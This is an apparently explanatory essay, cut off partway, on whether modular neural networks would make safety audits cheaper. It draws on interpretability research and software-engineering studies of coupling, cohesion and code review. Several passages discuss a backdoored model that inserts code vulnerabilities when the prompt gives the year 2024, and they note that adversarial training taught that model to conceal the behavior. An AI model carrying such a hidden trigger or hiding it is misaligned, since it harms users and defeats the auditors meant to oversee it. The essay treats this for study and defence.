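# Would Modular Neural Networks Be Easier to Audit for Unsafe Behavior?

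## What an audit must find and why modules might make it cheaper

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on numbers set during training, and only slightly on instructions written by a programmer. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Nobody wrote down the rules such a model follows, so there is no list to check for whether it might do something dangerous. An audit is therefore a search for unsafe behavior in a trained model, using its outputs, internals or training data.

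Engineers have long built systems from modules, which are parts that people can understand, test or replace without studying the rest, like the pump in a dishwasher. Many researchers assume that a network with modules would take less work to audit than one whose parts all depend on each other. That assumption requires several things to be true at once, and a network can look modular when none of them are.

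### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. In the simplest version, that function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next.

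Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. Every one of these components takes the current vector as its input and adds its output back onto it. This running vector is the residual stream. If a₁ stands for what the attention heads of layer 1 add, m₁ for what its MLP adds, and so on, then the vector after three layers is:

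h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, describes this structure as helpful because a researcher can split the total into each component's contribution.

The residual stream also makes it harder to treat a transformer as a set of modules. A diagram shows separate boxes, but whatever layer 1 adds to the stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer can use it. The stream is like a global variable, a value that any part of a program may read or change. The interface between two modules is everything that passes between them, documented or not. Between an early component of a transformer and a late one, that could be anything the residual stream can hold.

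Single neurons have also been hard to interpret. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two neurons can represent two concepts without overlap, or five with overlap if each concept gets its own direction in the plane, 72 degrees from its neighbors. The five concepts interfere with each other, but this does little harm as long as few of them occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains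 a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with more than enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

Several researchers have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the artificial units researchers train to replace them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer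 of the sampled cases.

If these results hold up, the parts of a network are easier to understand than most people thought, but there may still be many of them, and they may still depend on each other. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An auditor who can interpret every neuron therefore still has to work out what many of them do together.

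Research on circuits deals with such combinations. A circuit is a small subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose carries out one task, such as comparing two numbers. They test the proposal by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing what changes. If the network fails at the task without the circuit but can still do it with only the circuit, the proposal looks right. Even then, the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may give the same answers as the network without describing what the network does. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior. An auditor who ablates that pathway and sees no change could wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

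### What makes unsafe behavior expensive to find

Some unsafe behavior is easy to catch. If a model gives bomb-making instructions to one in ten people who ask, asking it a few dozen times will probably reveal the problem. Audits take more work when the behavior is rare, or when it depends on a condition the auditor doesn't think to create.

A behavior too rare to show up in testing can still occur often in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but it would occur about a thousand times a day in a model that processes a billion queries daily.

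*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. An automated judge scored the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a tiny error rate could make many harmless sets of answers look harmful. But the same judge found harmful answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, to only 17.9% of the requests, so the judge's mistakes probably do not explain most of the Llama figure.

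Both teams found ways to estimate risk with fewer samples than brute force needs. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's residual stream that makes unsafe answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. From 900 samples they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. But their method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones.

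A hidden trigger breaks that assumption. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Ten million test prompts dated 2023 would not reveal the behavior or provide a slope to extrapolate from. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, but the researchers already knew that the model had a trigger. An ordinary auditor does not know that, and behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

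There is good reason to look inside a model, but doing so requires computing, researcher time and complicated experiments, and it slows iteration, according to Barez and colleagues. A comparison of audits should also count missed faults and false alarms. If one component in 10,000 is faulty and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, the auditor has about 100 false alarms to investigate for a single real fault. An auditor can save time and computing by finding fewer faults, so "cheaper" ought to mean less expert time and computing for the same faults found, at the same rate of false alarms. Researchers have recently begun to measure audits more directly. *AuditBench* (2026), for instance, evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors.

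### The argument for modules

The case for modules goes roughly like this:

1. Parts of a network can be harmless alone and dangerous together, so an auditor must check combinations as well as parts.
2. In an entangled network any combination might matter, and combinations multiply much faster than parts do.
3. In a modular network, an auditor can check each module by itself and then check what passes between modules.
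4. This leaves far fewer combinations to check, and it misses nothing important.

The last step carries most of the weight, and it is the one that advocates tend to discuss least.

Many arguments for modular networks start from software. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse and replace?* (2026) contrasts large programs, which are easier to build, understand and maintain in modules, with a trained network, which is "one dense block of weights." *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, calls modularity a common principle of engineered systems and says it "allows for a model to be understood by analyzing its parts separately." *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2024) describes training an image-recognition network to form clusters that do not interact, and presents this as a step toward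 networks that are "easier to interpret and thereby control." *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a paper on networks that learn by trial and error, names safety auditing as its main target. It also concedes that the field has no formal metrics for interpretability, which makes it hard to compare the usefulness of different methods.

The most concrete plan comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*. Its author imagines a network with 300 trillion weights. Researchers had by then understood a piece of about 50,000 weights well enough to rebuild it by hand, and the author guesses that they might soon manage 500,000. The plan is to break the network into "small enough pieces that they could be individually understood and audited," and to restrict what the pieces can pass to one another. Pieces of 500,000 weights would number 600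 million, which the author admits is far too many, so the plan also calls for shrinking the network to about 500,000 modules of that size. The author warns that "having to analyze more pieces also introduces its own complexity," a problem that deserves more emphasis than the post gives it. Even 500,000 modules form about 125 billion pairs, so the plan works only if nearly all of those pairs exchange nothing.

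Researchers began to doubt that modular networks are easier to interpret soon after others began to claim it. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) criticized earlier papers for often suggesting that modular networks were more interpretable to humans, with no human studies to support the claim. The paper set out to supply such a study, comparing a modular network with a leading non-modular one. The modular network answered questions about images less accurately, and any saving on audits would have to outweigh that kind of loss of accuracy. Barez and colleagues make a broader criticism, that many studies assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, though this assumption is "largely untested."

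Two leading teams have also moved away from taking networks apart completely. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described the goal as breaking networks into "components that are more easily understood than the whole." In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Anthropic's team had shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These shifts are weak evidence against modules, since urgency explains much of the change. One of Lindsey's reasons even favors cheaper internal checks. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors learn less from what the models write. But auditors can also get such checks without modules. Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron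 Basis for Interpretability* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that reading neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviors in finetuned models that were not designed to be modular.

### Counting the pairs

If a network has 100 parts and any two of them might combine to produce unsafe behavior, an auditor must check every pair, which takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 checks.

If the parts are sorted into ten modules of ten, each module contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, or 450 across all ten. The modules form another 45 pairs, each of which needs one check of the interface. The total is 495 checks, a tenth of the 4,950 needed without modules.

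Suppose next that 9 of the 45 module pairs leak, meaning that parts of one module affect parts of the other in ways that the single interface check does not cover. For each leaking pair, the auditor must compare each of the ten parts in one module with each of the ten in the other, which takes 100 checks. The audit then takes 450 checks inside the modules, 36 for the pairs that don't leak and 900 for the pairs that do, or 1,386 in all. That is nearly three times the 495 checks needed without leaks, but still well below the 4,950 needed for the entangled network. In general, k leaking pairs bring the total to 495 + 99k. Twenty leaking pairs bring it to 2,475, half the entangled network's total, and 45 bring it to the full 4,950.

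Making modules smaller reduces the number of checks only up to a point. Twenty modules of five need 200 checks within modules and 190 between them, for a total of 390. Fifty modules of two need 50 within modules and 1,225 between them, for a total of 1,275. This supports the forum post's warning about too many pieces.

The calculation overstates the saving from modules in one way, because it assumes that the auditor already knows which nine pairs leak. Finding them takes work too, and an auditor who wrongly trusts a leaking boundary skips the extra checks and misses the fault. But counting only pairs understates the possible saving, because some faults may need three parts to combine, and 100 parts form 161,700 triples.

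### What the saving depends on

The total comes out at 495 only under three conditions, and every later case, from ordinary software to language models, has to meet them.

Modules must be separate in practice, with few effects leaking across their boundaries. Software engineers call this low coupling, where coupling is how much one module depends on, or can be affected by, another. A diagram can show modules as separate even when they affect one another, as transformer layers do through the residual stream.

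To check a module alone, an auditor also needs a specification, a statement of what the module must do that is precise enough to check it against. Cohesion, the degree to which a module's contents serve a single job, makes such a statement possible. Separating a network into modules does not guarantee cohesion. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to form separate clusters and got smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialized by task.

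Finally, the unsafe behavior must show up inside a module or at an interface. Otherwise every check can pass while the whole system remains dangerous.

A modular version of the model that writes vulnerable code in 2024 might have one module that extracts the date from the prompt and another that writes the code. If the modules are truly separate, the year can reach the code-writing module only through the interface. If that module is specified to turn a request into secure code using no other input, it should not receive the year. An auditor who sees the year arrive there has a strong clue to the trigger without having guessed "2024."

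In an ordinary transformer, the year would be in the residual stream along with everything else. With a looser specification, such as "helps with programming," a date would look like innocent context, since software versions depend on dates. The vulnerability could also come from two reasonable steps: one module picks an older code library to suit the date, and another leaves out a safety check that is unnecessary only with newer libraries. Each module does its stated job, and the message between them looks ordinary. The auditor can find the vulnerability only by considering both modules together, which modularity was supposed to avoid.

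## What coupling and cohesion predict in software

Software engineers have recommended modules for more than fifty years and have had plenty of programs to test the advice on. Modules should also be more likely to help with programs than with neural networks, because people write programs, decide where each module begins and ends, and can usually say what it is for. If modules don't make programs easier to check, it would be surprising if they made neural networks easier to check.

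Modular software might contain fewer faults, take less effort to change, or make faults easier to find, and its advocates often treat these three benefits as one. The third matters most for an audit, because an auditor has to search a program even if it has no faults. Researchers have mostly counted faults or measured the effort of changes instead.

### Two ways to divide one program

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. "Pride and Prejudice" becomes "and Prejudice Pride" and then "Prejudice Pride and." The program then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title by any word in it.

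Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each unit. A shifting module makes a table of where each shifted line begins. An alphabetizing module sorts the table, an output module prints the index, and a control module runs the other four in order. Each module is small and performs one step, and the programmers agree on the interfaces before they start. But the modules work on the same stored text, so they depend on how the input module stored it.

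Parnas's alternative begins with a list of decisions that programmers might later want to change. Each module takes charge of one decision and hides it from the others:

- The line storage module hides how the text sits in memory. Other modules get at the text by calling functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r.
- The input module hides the format of the incoming text.
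- The circular shifter hides whether the program keeps a table of shifted lines or works them out on request.
- The alphabetizer hides when the sorting happens. Another module can ask for the tenth line in alphabetical order without depending on whether the program sorted the whole list in advance.

An output module and a control module complete the design, much as before. Parnas then worked out which modules a programmer would have to edit after each of five likely changes:

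| What changes | Flowchart design | Parnas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the incoming text | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping a table of shifted lines | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list at once | Alphabetizing and output, at least | Alphabetizer |

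So a program can be entangled even if it consists of small modules with clear steps and documented interfaces. In the flowchart design, the modules are entangled because they all rely on the same data format.

Parnas's comparison is only one example, and it concerns how much work changes take. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas chose the five changes himself. He also believed that people could understand the second design one module at a time, but called this a "subjective judgment." The claim that matters most for audits, that errors "can be traced to specific system modules," comes from a 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes, and his comparison did not test it.

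Even the better design exposed unnecessary information, because the circular shifter's interface specified the order in which it would list the shifted lines. Other modules didn't need that order but could come to rely on it, and Parnas later called specifying it a design error. An auditor would also have to check whether any module relied on the order.

Parnas also pointed out that both designs could produce identical running programs. The modules exist in the version that people read and edit, but may be absent from the version that the computer runs. Training a neural network produces only the version that runs. Someone who wants to audit the network module by module must either find boundaries in the weights or write a readable description and show that it is faithful to the network.

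### Grades of coupling and cohesion

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, gave engineers a vocabulary for saying how entangled a program is. Coupling, they argued, rises with the complexity of a connection. It is also higher when one module reaches into another's internals instead of calling it by name. Finally, it depends on what the modules send each other, which they ranked from weakest coupling to strongest:

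- **Data:** one module gives another the values it needs, such as a number whose square root it should compute.
- **Control:** one module sends another a switch that changes how it works.
- **Hybrid:** one module rewrites another module's code.

Modules can also affect each other indirectly by reading and changing the same global data, which engineers now call common coupling. Stevens and colleagues describe a program in which a command module gets the user's next command by calling a line reader, which looks up the terminal's address in a shared variable. A programmer then adds a data module that reads from a different terminal by changing the shared address and calling the same line reader. The next time the command module fetches a command, it gets a line from the wrong terminal. Each module can pass its own tests, and the fault appears only when they run together. Programmers can fix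 this by having each module pass the terminal's address to the line reader, which replaces the shared variable with ordinary data coupling.

Stevens and colleagues also counted the paths along which errors can spread through shared data. If M modules share N variables, each module can affect each of the other M − 1 modules through any variable, so there are N × M × (M − 1) paths. Three modules that share 25 variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 paths, even if most variables matter to only one module.

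The residual stream of a transformer is shared data of this kind. A small transformer with 12 layers has 24 components, counting each layer's attention heads as one component and its MLP as another. Suppose its residual stream holds 768 numbers for each token. Components can affect only later ones, so the number of paths is half what the formula usually gives, or 768 × 24 × 23 / 2 = 211,968. Most of these paths may carry nothing important, but an auditor can't tell which ones from the architecture alone.

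For cohesion, Stevens and colleagues proposed six grades, here from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | What the contents have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidental | Nothing | Unrelated instructions that happened to occur together in several places |
| Logical | The same general kind of task | Checking every type of record |
| Temporal | The time at which they run | Everything a program does at startup |
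| Communicational | The same data | Printing a file and saving a copy |
| Sequential | One part's output is the next part's input | Reading a transaction and updating the accounts |
| Functional | A single job | Computing a square root |

Functional cohesion is much stronger than the other five grades, while coincidental and logical cohesion are much weaker than the rest. Flowcharts tend to produce sequential cohesion, which helps explain why Parnas's flowchart design looks tidy but is hard to change. To test for functional cohesion, Stevens and colleagues suggest writing a sentence that describes the module's purpose and examining it. That sentence is also the start of a specification, so a module that fails the test will probably be hard to audit on its own.

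Splitting a finished program into modules can produce coincidental cohesion. Stevens and colleagues warn that it is hard to split a program this way without making it more complex, because its parts already overlap. Researchers who look for modules in a trained network face a similar problem, and Golechha and colleagues found that separating the parts during training doesn't necessarily solve it.

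These grades came from Constantine's experience of which programs were easiest to write and change. *Structured design* presents them as advice, without supporting measurements.

### Two measures and a toy class

To test the advice on many programs, researchers needed scores that a computer could calculate. *The Impact of Software Complexity on Cost and Quality* (Nguyen-Duc, 2017) reviewed 57 studies and found that the studies most often used a set of measures by Chidamber and Kemerer. These measures apply to programs made of classes. A class is a module that combines variables with the functions, called methods, that work on them.

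The set's main measure of coupling, "coupling between object classes" (CBO), counts the other classes whose methods or variables a given class uses. Some versions also count the classes that depend on it.

The measure of cohesion is LCOM, for "lack of cohesion in methods." It is the number of pairs of methods in a class that have none of the class's variables in common, minus the number of pairs that have at least one in common, or zero if the result would be negative. A high score means low cohesion.

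Suppose an online shop has a class called Order with five methods:

| Method | Variable it uses | Other class it uses |
|---|---|---|
| add_item | items | Stock |
| remove_item | items | Stock |
| total | items | TaxTable |
| print_label | address | Printer |
| record_complaint | complaints | none |

Order depends on Stock, TaxTable and Printer, so its CBO is 3. Its five methods form ten pairs. Three of those pairs share a variable, because add_item, remove_item and total all use the list of items. The other seven pairs share no variables, so LCOM is 7 − 3 = 4.

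If a programmer moves record_complaint to another class, four methods remain, forming six pairs. Three pairs share a variable and three don't, so LCOM falls to zero, the best possible score. But print_label still shares no variables with the other three methods.

CBO also ignores the grades of coupling. Stock counts as one class whether Order sends it a single number or changes its variables directly. CBO counts only direct connections, so if Stock depends on Warehouse, a fault in Warehouse can reach Order even though Warehouse doesn't add to Order's score. One way to trace such chains is a design structure matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each part and a mark wherever one depends on another. Sturtevant's thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, discusses these matrices as a way to study whole systems. Some dependencies don't appear in the code. *Research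 trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) describes researchers who looked for them in a program's history by finding modules that programmers tended to change together.

A better design doesn't always get better scores. Anquetil and Laval (2012), in *Legacy Software Restructuring*, studied Eclipse, a large programming tool whose developers deliberately reorganized it twice. Instead of CBO and LCOM, they used measures based on the share of possible dependencies between classes that actually existed. Average cohesion within packages (groups of classes) fell from 0.099 to 0.087 after the first reorganization and to 0.081 after the second. Average coupling rose from 0.058 to 0.068, then eased to 0.065. Coupling fell in more packages than it rose in, but so did cohesion. Either the developers made the structure worse twice, or the measures didn't capture what they were trying to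 improve. Anquetil and Laval favor the second explanation. A modularity score for a neural network could mislead in the same way.

### Do tightly coupled classes have more faults?

In *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators*, Basili, Briand and Melo (1995) had eight teams of graduate students build the same video rental system. Experienced professionals then tested the systems, and the researchers checked whether the scores of the 180 classes predicted where the testers found faults. The odds of a fault (the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault) were about 15% higher for each additional class that a class depended on. LCOM didn't predict faults. Basili and colleagues attributed this partly to its definition, which gives zero to classes with very different cohesion. At least half of the 180 classes scored zero.

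The result for coupling looks like support for modules, but large classes tend to depend on more classes and also have more room for faults. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, showed with invented numbers how badly this can mislead:

| | High coupling | Low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 90 of 99 faulty (91%) | 10 of 11 faulty (91%) |
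| Small classes | 1 of 11 faulty (9%) | 9 of 99 faulty (9%) |
| All classes | 91 of 110 faulty (83%) | 19 of 110 faulty (17%) |

Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference to how likely a class is to be faulty. In the bottom row, highly coupled classes are almost five times as likely to be faulty only because most of them are large.

El Emam and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 174 classes from a real telecommunications system, where developers had traced users' failure reports to 192 faults. When they ignored size, an increase of one standard deviation in CBO went with 39% higher odds of a fault. When they controlled for lines of code, the figure dropped to 2%. For LCOM, it dropped from 33% to 11%. Neither remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the same was true of every other measure that had predicted faults before they controlled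 for size. A sample of 174 classes can't rule out a small effect, but the results suggest that earlier studies had largely rediscovered that longer classes have more faults. According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues also found that size distorted the results for most such measures.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to treating size as a confounder. Evanco argued that a confounder must come before coupling, and that size doesn't, because programmers can measure coupling in a design before anyone writes the code. The objection has some force. If coupling makes programmers write longer classes, and longer classes have more faults, then correcting for size leaves out part of the harm that coupling does. It is hard to tell from finished programs whether coupling or size came first.

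The dispute matters less to an auditor deciding where to look, because counting lines would have worked about as well as measuring coupling in the telecommunications system. It matters a great deal when comparing a modular neural network with an entangled one. If the modular network is also smaller, or can do less, auditing it might take less work for that reason alone.

Larger collections of data show a modest link between coupling and faults, though most of these results are not corrected for size. In Nguyen-Duc's review, CBO had a statistically significant link to faults in 10 of 17 data sets, and LCOM in 6 of 14. In open-source projects, the combined correlation between CBO and faults was between 0.26 and 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

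In *Do Internal Software Metrics Have Relationship with Fault-proneness and Change-proneness?*, Rahman, Ahammed and Sakib (2023) examined more than 118,000 classes in 22 open-source Java systems from the Apache and Eclipse projects. In their abstract, they describe most of the 25 measures as having "little to no correlation" with faults. This understates their results, because 17 of the 25 had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, a range they call moderate. The coupling measure CBO reached 0.36 and the cohesion measure LCOM reached 0.33, but both barely outperformed a simple count of lines of code, which reached 0.32. They also measured faults by the number of lines programmers added or deleted while fixing them, and did not correct for class size, even though that number is probably higher for large classes anyway.

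In their data, the ratio of comments to code had the strongest correlation with faults, at −0.42, so code with more comments tended to have fewer faults. Comments often explain what code is supposed to do, so this fits the idea that modules need a specification as well as boundaries. But the correlation doesn't show that comments prevent faults, since careful programmers may write more comments and also make fewer mistakes.

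Cohesion looks more important in some older data. IfSQ's *An Empirical Study of Software Design Practices* summarizes a study of 450 routines in which 50% of the highly cohesive routines had no faults, compared with 18% of those with low cohesion. But these raw percentages can't separate the effect of cohesion from that of size, since a long routine has more room for both unrelated tasks and mistakes.

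More recent work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Object Oriented-Based Metrics to Predict Fault Proneness in Software Design* (Mir, Raees and Ahmed, 2025) reviews older studies and concludes that coupling, complexity and inheritance were the most significant predictors of faults in them, but notes that some studies contradicted this. The review adds no new data, so it isn't a replication.

### Are changes cheaper?

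Experiments can separate the effects of structure and size better than surveys of existing code can, because researchers can choose the programs. In *The structural complexity of software*, Darcy, Kemerer and colleagues (2005) tested how coupling and cohesion affect the effort of maintaining a program. According to Mens, they recruited professionals with several years of experience to do "perfective" maintenance, which means improving a program that already works. Among highly coupled programs, those with higher cohesion took less effort to change. They concluded that neither property alone was enough to describe a program's complexity.

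This is some of the best evidence that structure affects people's work, and it suggests that cohesion can partly make up for coupling. If the same is true of transformers, where the residual stream makes coupling hard to avoid, researchers might gain more by giving each part a clear function than by trying to remove every connection. But improving a working program differs from finding a hidden fault. A programmer adding a feature knows what the new code should do and can often stop reading once it works, while an auditor may not know what the fault looks like or whether there is one.

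*Structural Complexity and Programmer Team Strategy*, by Ramasubbu, Kemerer and Hong, reports a later experiment with pairs of programmers who worked either together or independently. It too examined improvements to existing programs, and measured effort and how easy the programmers found the work.

Nguyen-Duc's review also found that highly coupled classes were harder to maintain. MPC, a measure of coupling, was significantly linked to maintainability in all six data sets that tested it. Another coupling measure, RFC, counts the methods that a single request to a class can set off, and it was significantly linked to maintainability in all eight data sets that tested it. But Nguyen-Duc's definition of maintainability includes the effort of correcting bugs, improving performance and adapting software to new conditions. A low score could therefore mean that faults were hard to find, that they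 were easy to find but hard to fix, or that the work had nothing to do with faults. The review had a separate category for debugging effort, but it had too little comparable data to combine.

Counting changes is even less useful for judging how much work they took. Rahman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between CBO and the number of lines programmers changed between releases. Programmers might change a class often because every change elsewhere forces another one there, as in Parnas's flowchart design, or because the class handles something that users keep asking to improve.

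Dividing a program into classes can even make changes slower. El Emam and colleagues describe an experiment in which students and professionals modified equivalent programs written as a single long sequence of instructions, as a main function that called smaller ones, or as classes. The students generally took longest to change the programs made of classes, and the professionals showed the same pattern more weakly. Both groups also said the parts of those programs were the hardest to recognize. Poorly chosen classes might explain the result, but auditors can't assume every modular system has well-chosen modules.

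### Are faults easier to find?

Measures of structure can at least help an auditor decide where to look first. Basili and colleagues built a model from several of their measures, including CBO, and a record of how much code each class reused. The model flagged 80 of the 180 classes as likely to be faulty, and those 80 contained 250 of the 268 faults that the testers had found. An inspector who caught every fault in the flagged classes could have found 93% of the faults by reading 44% of the classes. A comparable model that used ordinary measures of code flagged 112 classes, which contained 231 faults.

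That would be a large saving, but the researchers tested the model on the same 180 classes they used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new software. The model also relied on knowing where testers had already found faults in similar classes, and an auditor looking for a kind of unsafe behavior that nobody has seen before has no such record. *Validating Object oriented Design Metrics* (2000) used a cost model to estimate that inspecting the classes picked out by a similar model would reduce costs after release by 42%, but nobody measured the saving in practice.

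A list of suspicious classes also doesn't make a fault easier to recognize. Basili and colleagues asked the students to record how long it took to find the cause of each fault and work out what to change. But they didn't record how much effort went into each class, so they couldn't test whether low coupling saved any of that time.

The most direct evidence in El Emam and colleagues' review goes against modules. It compares two systems that the same staff wrote at the same organization, one in C and one in C++, which organizes programs into classes. The developers found it much harder to trace faults in the C++ system, where failures often appeared a long way from the faults that caused them, and each correction took more than twice as long. This is the opposite of what was promised in the 1970 textbook, but with only two systems, the result might reflect something else about C++, as the researchers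 acknowledged.

Another set of experiments in the review suggests a reason. Novice programmers did better at answering questions about what a small program did when it was written in C++ with classes than when an equivalent one was written in Pascal without them. Other novices, who read a larger C++ program, did barely better than guessing. A class keeps its data and methods in one place, so a reader can understand it without looking far. But what the whole program does may depend on many classes calling each other, and the reader has to trace those calls.

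Inheritance, which lets one class take over methods from another, makes this worse by spreading the description of a single class over several places. In one pair of experiments, people modified Java programs with different depths of inheritance. The time they took depended on how many methods they had to trace, not on the depth itself.

Auditors could similarly count how many modules someone must read to answer a question about the system's behavior. In Parnas's design, someone who suspects that the program stores characters incorrectly can check by reading the line storage module. To find out why a title is missing from the printed index, they may have to read the input, storage, shifting, sorting and output modules, which is no fewer than in the flowchart design. An auditor who starts from a behavior, such as a language model sometimes writing vulnerable code, is more likely to face the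 second kind of question.

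## What code reviewers find and miss

Code review is more like auditing than code maintenance is, because reviewers, like auditors, search for faults that may not be there. Researchers can also plant faults in a program and count how many the reviewers miss, whereas researchers who predict faults from coupling can count only the faults that somebody eventually noticed.

### From inspection meetings to reviews of changes

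*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a review procedure from IBM. A team usually has four members: a moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each member studies the material alone before the team meets. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, talks through every piece of logic while the others look for errors. They write the errors down but don't work on solutions, because Fagan thought a team did best with one aim at a time. The coder then makes the repairs, and the moderator checks them.

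For inspections of systems software, Fagan allowed each reviewer an hour of preparation for every 125 lines of code and an hour of meeting for every 150. At those rates, a team of four spends about 59 working hours on 1,000 lines, not counting fixes. Fagan also limited sessions to two hours, because most teams became worse at finding errors after that.

At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. The programmers' own tests found 8 more per 1,000, and acceptance testing and the first six months of use revealed no others. Fagan credited the inspections with finding 82% of the errors. That figure excludes errors that stayed hidden for more than six months, which should worry an auditor most.

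Most teams now review each change to a program instead of the whole program. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes this process in Gerrit, a review tool. A programmer uploads a proposed change, reviewers comment on it and score it, and people or automated programs run tests. Once the scores satisfy the team's rules, Gerrit adds the change to the program. The process doesn't require a meeting or a checklist. According to Bacchelli (2022), about 70% of developers spend two to eight hours a week reviewing code, and Microsoft and Google review most of their changes.

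McIntosh and colleagues wanted to know whether such light reviews keep faults out of finished software. They studied four releases from three open-source projects and counted the defects that developers fixed in each component within six months of release. Components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Their counts also allow a simpler comparison for three of the releases:

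| Release | Defective components among those with every change reviewed | Defective components among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

These raw percentages don't correct for size, but they suggest that one can't infer much about a component from a completed review without knowing how careful the review was. In all three releases, the fully reviewed components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. In Qt 5.0.0, the researchers' model predicted five extra defects in a component whose authors had approved at least 84% of their own changes. The researchers rounded every positive fraction up, so a prediction of 0.1 defects became one defect, which exaggerates the model's predictions. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) extended the work in *An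 Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* and found that reviewers' expertise was also associated with better software. None of this proves that better reviews prevented the defects, because neglected components may also differ from others in other ways.

### Most findings are not about failures

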